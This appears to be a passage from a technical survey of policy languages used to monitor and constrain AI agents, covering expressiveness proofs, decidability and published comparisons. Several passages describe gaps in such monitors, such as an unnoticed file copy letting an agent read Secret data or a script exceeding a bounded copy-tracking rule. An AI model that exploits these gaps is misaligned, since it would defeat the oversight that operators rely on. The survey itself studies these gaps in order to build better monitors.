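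Sankar and colleagues audited those 88 guarded runs. Some flags were mistakes by the judge, which flagged 18 roaming activations because it lacked the information that the phone was abroad. Others concerned requirements that the Lean policy left out, such as a limit on total extra mobile data. In a smaller group, the evidence was wrong. A separate model had simulated the customer's confirmation screen, and in one case it recorded an approval without the payment limit the customer had set.

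Both systems also assume that the facts they receive are accurate and that every relevant action passes through the monitor. Tether gets its facts from a program that infers file and network actions from the operating system's records. If this program missed a copy of a Secret file, the copy would keep a lower label and the agent could read it. The proof would still be valid, because it covers only the actions that the program reports. Sistla and colleagues test this program on randomly generated workflows but have not proved it correct.

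### The effort compared with Cedar

A Cedar author writes no proofs, and the automatic comparison of policies that Cutler and colleagues tested took a fraction of a second.

Cedar's development gives an idea of how much work proofs take. *How We Built Cedar* reports 5,714 lines of proof for 1,673 lines of Lean code, or 3.4 lines of proof for each line of code. The 532-line validator alone needed 4,686 lines of proof. Lean checks all the proofs and compiles the code in about three minutes, so nearly all the work is in writing the proofs. While working on a proof that the validator always finishes, the developers also found a case in which it would run forever, a bug that testing would probably have missed.

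A proof about one company's policy can be much shorter, as the argument about Secret data suggests. But an edit to the policy can break the proof, and a person or a model then has to repair it. Sistla and colleagues had a language model propose each new version of their policy, then ran it on recorded traces and checked the seven properties again in Lean.

Models can reduce the work of writing proofs, but someone still has to read the theorems. A model could prove that data labelled Secret never leaves the company, but that proof wouldn't cover a payroll file labelled only Sensitive. A failed proof attempt is also harder to interpret than a result from Cedar's analyser, because the property may be false or the proof may be hard to find.

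## What each language can state, and what can be proved about its policies

A Lean proof settles one question about one policy. Logicians have also proved results about whole languages. They have shown that some languages cannot express certain rules, and that some questions about policies are ones no program can answer in every case.

### Rules that a language cannot express

We can prove that a language cannot express a rule by finding two traces that the rule treats differently but every policy in the language treats alike.

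**Stateless rules.** Suppose the agent proposes an $80 refund to Ana at 10:05. In one case she passed an identity check at 10:00, and in the other nobody has checked her identity. Rule 2 allows the refund in the first case and forbids it in the second, but a stateless engine receives identical requests, so it gives identical answers. Audits and automated reasoning both rely on this consistency, as InfoQ notes.

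The argument no longer applies if the host adds an attribute such as `minutesSinceCheck`, because the two requests then differ. The host must then store enough information to distinguish such histories. With ten customers, it must distinguish all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of recently checked customers, since the next refund could be for any of the ten.

**Temporal logic without data.** An LTL or MTL formula describes each event with a fixed list of true-or-false statements, so only a finite number of descriptions exist. The number of possible customers has no limit. There must therefore be two customers, say Yan and Zoe, whose identity checks have the same description and whose refunds do too. Compare these traces, with the same times in both:

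- a check of Yan, then a refund to Yan
- a check of Yan, then a refund to Zoe

No formula can distinguish the refunds, but rule 2 allows only the one to Yan. The retailer can write one clause for each customer on a fixed list, but it must add a clause whenever someone new signs up.

To state rule 2, a logic with data must also let formulas compare values from different moments. Gianola and colleagues describe an earlier monitoring method that could check the amount in rule 1 but, without such comparisons, could not match the customers in rule 2.

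**Even numbers.** Suppose a tool called `toggle_pause` pauses refunds if they are running and resumes them if they are paused. The agent may issue refunds only after an even number of calls to it. A regular expression in Sapien's notation can express this:

```
(issue_refund + (toggle_pause . toggle_pause))*
```

LTL cannot. To see why, consider traces that contain only calls to `toggle_pause`. Every LTL formula "settles" on these traces, meaning that beyond some length its answer never changes:

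- The statement "this call is `toggle_pause`" is true at every length.
- Formulas built with "not" and "and" settle once their parts have settled.
- "Next *f*" has the same answer as *f* on a trace one call shorter, so it settles one call later than *f*.
- "*f* until *g*" settles after *f* and *g* have. If *g* is true from then on, the whole formula is true. If both are false, it is false. If only *f* is true, the answer is the same as on a trace one call shorter, so it stays the same from then on.

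No LTL formula can express that the number of calls is even, because the answer changes with every call. Adding past operators doesn't change this, because any LTL formula about a whole trace that uses them has an equivalent without them.

Counting operators like those added to MFOTL can express evenness if the language can also compute remainders. Fixed points, a form of recursion, can express it too. Amara and colleagues present a timed logic with fixed points and prove that it is strictly more expressive than both MTL and TPTL, a timed logic whose expressiveness lies between that of MTL and the new logic. None of the retailer's six rules depends on evenness, but the result helps with rule 6.

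**Any number of steps.** Suppose a first-order formula could express "derived from the payroll file through any number of copies". Take a trace of *m* calls to `toggle_pause` and imagine two documents, A and B, at each step. Each A is copied from the previous B, and each B from the previous A:

```
A0 -> B1 -> A2 -> B3 -> A4 ...
B0 -> A1 -> B2 -> A3 -> B4 ...
```

If A0 is the payroll file, the document A*m* is derived from it exactly when *m* is even. First-order logic can describe this pattern of copies because each copy links neighbouring steps, so a first-order formula for "derived" would give one for "even". Neither formula exists, because Hans Kamp proved in 1968 that first-order formulas about the order of events in such traces can express only what LTL can, and LTL cannot express "even".

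The proof doesn't cover MFOTL's counting operators, which can get around the limit on evenness. It also leaves room for a practical compromise, since formulas can double the number of steps they cover:

```
reach1(x, y):  y is x, or a direct copy of x
reach2(x, y):  there is a z such that
               reach1(x, z) and reach1(z, y)
reach4(x, y):  there is a z such that
               reach2(x, z) and reach2(z, y)
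```

Ten doublings cover 1,024 copies. That would be enough for ordinary office work, but an agent running a script could make more than that in seconds.

### The cost of checking a trace and of analysing a policy

Before using a policy, a company may want to check whether anything can satisfy it and whether it agrees with another policy. If a language has "and" and "not", an algorithm for the first check can also be used for the second, because policies *P* and *Q* disagree exactly when something satisfies "*P* and not *Q*" or "*Q* and not *P*".

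| Language | Checking one request or trace | Can anything satisfy the policy? | Do two policies agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | usually linear time, at worst quadratic | decidable | decidable |
| LTL | time proportional to formula length × trace length | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| MFOTL | polynomial in the trace, for a fixed monitorable formula | undecidable | undecidable |
| Recursive Datalog without negation | polynomial in the facts, for a fixed policy | decidable | undecidable |
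| Lean | depends on the functions in the policy | undecidable | undecidable |

Cutler and colleagues give the figures for checking a Cedar request and attribute the quadratic cases to comparisons between sets. They also say that Rego's worst case is exponential, although typical authorization policies should take polynomial time.

In **LTL**, checking whether one trace satisfies a formula can take far less computation than finding out whether any trace does. Suppose a formula has 20 parts and a trace has 1,000 events. A program can work out whether each part is true at each event, starting with the smallest parts, in about 20,000 steps. To find out whether *any* trace satisfies the formula, a program must consider which combinations of parts can be true together, and there are up to 2²⁰, or about a million.

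PSPACE-complete problems can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory, and they are at least as hard as every other problem that can be. An LTL analyser can save memory by generating combinations as it needs them, but known methods can take exponential time.

Cedar policies can also be hard to analyze in theory. A policy condition can combine true-or-false attributes in any way, so checking whether it can be satisfied includes Boolean satisfiability, an NP-complete problem. The comparisons in the 2024 tests still took only a fraction of a second.

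The result of Cedar's analysis also depends on the schema. In one test, Cutler and colleagues took a policy that covered any action `in` a list containing `writeRepository` and `triageRepository`, and split it into two policies that used `==`, one for each action. The analyser confirmed that the two versions were equivalent. But when they added a new action to the `writeRepository` group, the versions differed, because `in` covers members of a group and `==` doesn't. A team therefore has to repeat the comparison after changing the schema.

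Monitoring a policy can be harder than comparing it with another. Software can compare LTL policies that include "every request is eventually followed by a grant", but Amara and colleagues explain that no monitor can decide whether that property holds, because later events can overturn either verdict.

### Why no algorithm can analyse every MFOTL policy

The proof turns a program into a policy that some trace satisfies exactly when the program stops. The program has two counters, each holding a whole number. It can add one to a counter, subtract one, or test whether a counter is zero and choose its next instruction accordingly. Marvin Minsky proved that such programs can simulate any other program, so no algorithm can determine for every such program whether it will stop.

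Suppose the first counter is the number of customers with an open support ticket. Its instructions become events:

| Instruction | Event | Condition just before the event |
|---|---|---|
| Add one | `open_ticket(c)` | *c* has no open ticket |
| Subtract one | `close_ticket(c)` | *c* has an open ticket |
| Continue if zero | `none_open` | no customer has an open ticket |
| Continue if not zero | `some_open` | some customer has an open ticket |

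MFOTL can express "*c* has an open ticket" with the operator from rule 4:

```
not close_ticket(c) since open_ticket(c)
```

The second counter works the same way, using open chats instead of tickets. The policy adds three more requirements:

- Each position in the trace holds one event, and a ticket or chat event names exactly one customer.
- Each event has an instruction number, and the next event follows the program.
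- The trace ends with the instruction to stop.

A trace that satisfies all of these is a complete record of the program running until it stops. If the program never stops, no such trace exists. An algorithm that could always determine whether some trace satisfies an MFOTL policy could therefore determine whether any given program stops, which is impossible. The same proof shows that no algorithm can always determine whether two policies agree, because the program runs forever exactly when this policy agrees with one that no trace satisfies.

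The policy contains no time windows, sums or amounts, so removing those features from MFOTL would not make the problem decidable.

For recursive Datalog, the usual proof starts from grammars. A recursive rule can recognise chains of facts in the same way that a grammar recognises strings of letters:

```
s(x, y) :- a(x, z), b(z, y).
s(x, y) :- a(x, z), s(z, w), b(w, y).
```

These rules accept any number of `a` links followed by the same number of `b` links. No algorithm can always tell whether one Datalog policy covers everything another does, because it could then do the same for context-free grammars, which is impossible.

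### Restricted policies that software can analyse

These proofs cover whole languages, but many useful policies avoid the features the proofs rely on. For example, both versions of rule 2 from the first section avoid them. One version accepts any passed check in the previous 15 minutes, while the other requires the customer's latest check to be a pass.

Both versions treat each customer separately. If they give different results on some trace, the difference is over a refund to a particular customer, such as Ana. Deleting all events about other customers doesn't change either result, because "once" and "since" depend only on Ana's events and their times. An analyser therefore needs to search only traces with one customer.

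With one customer, the formulas don't need quantifiers, so they become MTL formulas about passes, failures and refunds. Their analysis is decidable if every window covers a range of times, such as 0 to 15 minutes, rather than a single instant. In this example, the search would find a pass, then a failure, then a refund. The method would not work for formulas that use "previous" or "next", because deleting other customers' events changes which events are next to each other.

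In the broader monodic fragment, a temporal operator can apply only to a formula with at most one free variable. This fragment is decidable if its first-order part is also restricted, for instance by allowing only one-argument predicates and excluding equality. Without their time windows, rules 2, 4 and 5 can all take this form.

The undecidability proof above relies on equality to require that each event names *exactly one* customer. Without equality, a formula can't distinguish one customer from several who always act together, so the number of open tickets no longer works as a counter.

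The GDPR version of rule 4 is outside the fragment because it applies "since" to a customer and a purpose together. The simpler method still works for it. An analyser can pick one customer, one data item and one purpose, and delete all events about other combinations.

Software can also always determine whether one Datalog policy covers another if every recursive predicate has only one argument and the policy has no negation, although this can take a very long time. A predicate with one argument acts like a label on each document, and automata can track a finite set of labels.

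Rule 6 meets these conditions, because its only recursive predicate is `derived(d)`. So does a rule that Palumbo and colleagues use to block "toxic flows", in which an outgoing message depends on both untrusted and sensitive data:

```
deny(a) :- external_send(a), tainted(a), has_secret(a).
```

Its two recursive predicates, `tainted` and `has_secret`, each have one argument. The result doesn't cover the exception for documents that a manager has cleared, because that uses negation.

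### Policies over a limited history

Rule 3 doesn't treat customers separately, because its daily total covers all of them. An analyser could instead limit the length of the trace. For a limit of *k* events, it would create variables for each event's tool, customer, amount and time. "Once" would become alternatives joined by "or", and a quantifier over the customers in the trace would need at most *k* cases. The daily total would become a sum of *k* terms, in which a refund outside the window counts as zero. The resulting formula has no quantifiers, so an SMT solver can decide it.

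The limit on trace length has to suit the rule. Suppose one version of rule 3 blocks a refund if the total, including that refund, would exceed $5,000, and another blocks it if the total would reach $5,000. They differ only when the total is exactly $5,000. If rule 1 also caps each refund at $500, reaching that total takes at least ten refunds. A search of traces with up to nine events would find no difference, and the team might wrongly conclude that the versions are equivalent.

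A search limited to a fixed number of events can sometimes cover every case. Suppose a policy has a single 24-hour window and a separate control limits the agent to 100 logged events in any 24 hours. Events from before the window can't affect a decision, so a search of up to 100 events would find any possible disagreement. If windows are nested, their lengths add up. On AgentCore, a policy with three nested 24-hour windows could depend on events from up to 72 hours ago, or about 300 events under the same rate limit.

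This would make many Dogwood policies analysable in principle, although a search over hundreds of events could be slow. The search could also report false alarms. For example, the two versions might differ only after a series of refunds that the retailer's other policies would have blocked.

A search of this kind can't cover every case for a rule without a time window, because Ana's consent from January may still matter in July, after any number of other events. Considering one customer at a time works better for that rule.

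### The six rules in each language

In the table below, "yes" means the language can express the rule if the log contains the necessary events. "Host" means it can do so only by testing a value that other software computes from the history. "No" means it cannot express the rule either way.

| Language | 1. Refund limit | 2. Identity check | 3. Daily cap | 4. Consent | 5. Erasure | 6. Confidential files | What can be established before use |
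|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | yes | host | host | host | no | host | whether two policies differ, but not whether the host's code is right |
| Dogwood | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | host | the same, for policies without temporal conditions |
| MFOTL | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | host | whether policies differ, for restricted formulas |
| C-Trace's predicates | no | no | no | no | no | no | whether two sets of tables differ |
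| Agent-C | yes | host | host | host | no | host | some properties, if its solver finds an answer |
| Sapien | yes | yes | host | host | no | host | no general method, because policies can contain Python |
| Datalog in FORGE | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | whether policies differ, for restricted rules |
| LeanGuard | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | any property that someone can prove |
| Tether | no | no | no | no | no | yes | any property that someone can prove |

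No language can express all six rules. Only MFOTL can express rule 5, because the others decide whether to allow a proposed call and cannot require one. LeanGuard and Datalog can express the other five.

Some marks need qualification:

- **Dogwood:** The marks are for the open-source language. AgentCore's limits on sessions and time windows would change rules 3 and 4 to "host".
- **C-Trace:** The marks are for the built-in predicates, whose versions of rules 4 and 5 are too weak to count.
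- **Sapien:** Its policies last for one request, so even a "yes" covers only that task.
- **Datalog:** Rules 2 and 4 need explicit comparisons of timestamps. Rule 3 needs a sum, which plain Datalog lacks but FORGE's engine, Soufflé, provides.
- **LeanGuard:** Rule 6 needs a recursive Lean function and a log that records every copy.

The host may have to do a lot of work. Fuchs gives the example of a company officer who may transfer money at most five times a day, during office hours and from a registered device. With Cedar, other code would have to count the transfers. Fuchs warns that a value can change between when such code reads it and when the engine uses it.

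### Published comparisons between languages

Few researchers have written the same policies in several languages, and most of those who did left out rules about the past. The C-Trace study is an exception. Its Python, Rego and MFOTL versions of four GDPR predicates agreed on the test traces.

The speed tests by Cutler and colleagues are the most thorough comparison of ordinary access rules. Cutler and colleagues checked that Cedar, Rego and OpenFGA gave the same answer to every request, which is good evidence that the translations matched. To make them match, they changed some of the rules. Their GitHub model gives each repository a single owner, although OpenFGA's original allows several. They also extended OpenFGA's Google Drive model so that the owner of a folder can edit documents in its subfolders.

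In the same paper, Cutler and colleagues rate seven authorization languages on expressiveness, speed and support for analysis. They conclude that only Cedar has a translation to logic that is sound, complete and decidable. They acknowledge that parts of the comparison are subjective. Most of them worked at AWS, which developed Cedar.

#### Security tests

In 2024 AWS hired the security company Trail of Bits to compare Cedar, Rego and OpenFGA. According to Teleport's *Security Benchmarking Authorization Policy Engines*, Trail of Bits looked for threats common to policy languages, identified features that reduce them, and recommended improvements. It analysed the designs without running tests.

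The security firm Doyensec then built a test framework on this work, with funding from Teleport, which has an access-control engine of its own. Doyensec defined 27 test cases:

| Engine | Passed | Failed | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rego | 7 | 18 | 2 |
| Cedar | 17 | 4 | 6 |
| OpenFGA | 17 | 6 | 4 |
| Teleport | 17 | 4 | 6 |

These totals are a poor basis for choosing a language. They combine test results with predictions, which account for nine of Cedar's 21 passes and failures. Rego failed a test of set operations with 1,000 sets but passed with 10,000 and 100,000, which suggests something other than the number of sets caused the failure. Teleport discourages using the framework to compare engines and recommends it for tracking one engine over time.

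Many of the tests also penalise features that other languages lack. Rego failed a test of network functions, which didn't apply to the other three engines. Cedar has no regular expressions, so it couldn't fail the test in which they slowed the other engines down. The results do show a drawback of Rego's extra features, but the tests don't measure what those features let people do.

One of Cedar's predicted failures is the weakness already described for rule 1: Cedar skips a forbid that raises an error.

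#### Agreement with Cedar on 78 of 81 requests

*Brain API* (Chernov, 2026) presents a system that chooses between several ways of carrying out a task and records why it rejected the others. To test the system's simple rule language, Chernov translated part of an example Cedar policy for a streaming service. He then compared the translation's answers with Cedar's for all 81 combinations of user, action and resource in the example.

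| Cedar's answer | Requests | Same answer from Brain API |
|---|---|---|
| Deny | 71 | 71 |
| Allow | 10 | 7 |

Overall agreement is 96%, but a program that denied every request would have scored 88%. The result for allowed requests is therefore more informative, as Chernov points out. The three disagreements involved permits with time conditions that Brain API's language could not express. In each case, Brain API denied a request that Cedar allowed, which is the safer mistake.

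A more serious problem came up during translation, before the test. Cedar denies a request unless a rule permits it, but Brain API originally allowed anything that no rule prohibited. Without a fix, a translated Cedar policy would have allowed every request that no forbid rule covered.

Chernov also found that the language could express only 8 of 35 conditions in Cedar's examples. Another 24 compare one entity's attribute with another's, such as a document's owner with the current user, but Brain API can compare an attribute only with a fixed value.

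The other collection contained 49 policies for Kubernetes, a system for running software in containers. Of these, 45 use quantifiers, as in "every container's image must come from an approved source", and 19 use counts or sums. Comparisons with fixed values could express only three of the policies, and coverage rose to 28 when Chernov added simple quantifiers. Quantifiers, counts and sums are therefore common in real policies, even those that don't depend on past events.

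#### Chains of agents

In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, Tallam (2026) argues that existing policy engines lack five things that agents need:

- approval of a whole plan before any step runs
- requests that come from a chain of agents instead of a single user
- permissions that can only shrink as one agent delegates to another
- memory of earlier actions in the session
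- answers other than "allow" and "deny", such as changing an argument or asking a person

Newer systems already have some of these features. Dogwood, LeanGuard and FORGE have memory, Sapien sets the permitted sequences in advance, and Millstone and colleagues' proxy can do more than allow or deny.

Delegation is a better example of a gap in expressive power. Tallam defines an agent's authority as the permissions shared by every member of the delegation chain that led to it. Suppose a manager asks a planning agent to resolve a complaint, and the planner passes the task to a refund agent. If the planner isn't allowed to issue refunds, the refund agent shouldn't issue one on the planner's behalf, even though it normally has permission.

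A chain can have any number of agents, so a general rule needs recursion, as rule 6 does. If each agent has only one delegator for a given task, Datalog can express the rule in two lines:

```
blocked(a, p) :- agent(a), permission(p), not granted(a, p).
blocked(a, p) :- delegated(b, a), blocked(b, p).
```

An agent cannot use a permission that it lacks or that the agent delegating to it cannot use. In Cedar, the host would have to work out which permissions the agents share and include them in the request. Tallam calls putting session history into a stateless engine's input a "correctness and performance pathology". In Tallam's tests of the proposed engine's core, decisions took less than ten microseconds, but the full system has not yet been tested with working agents.
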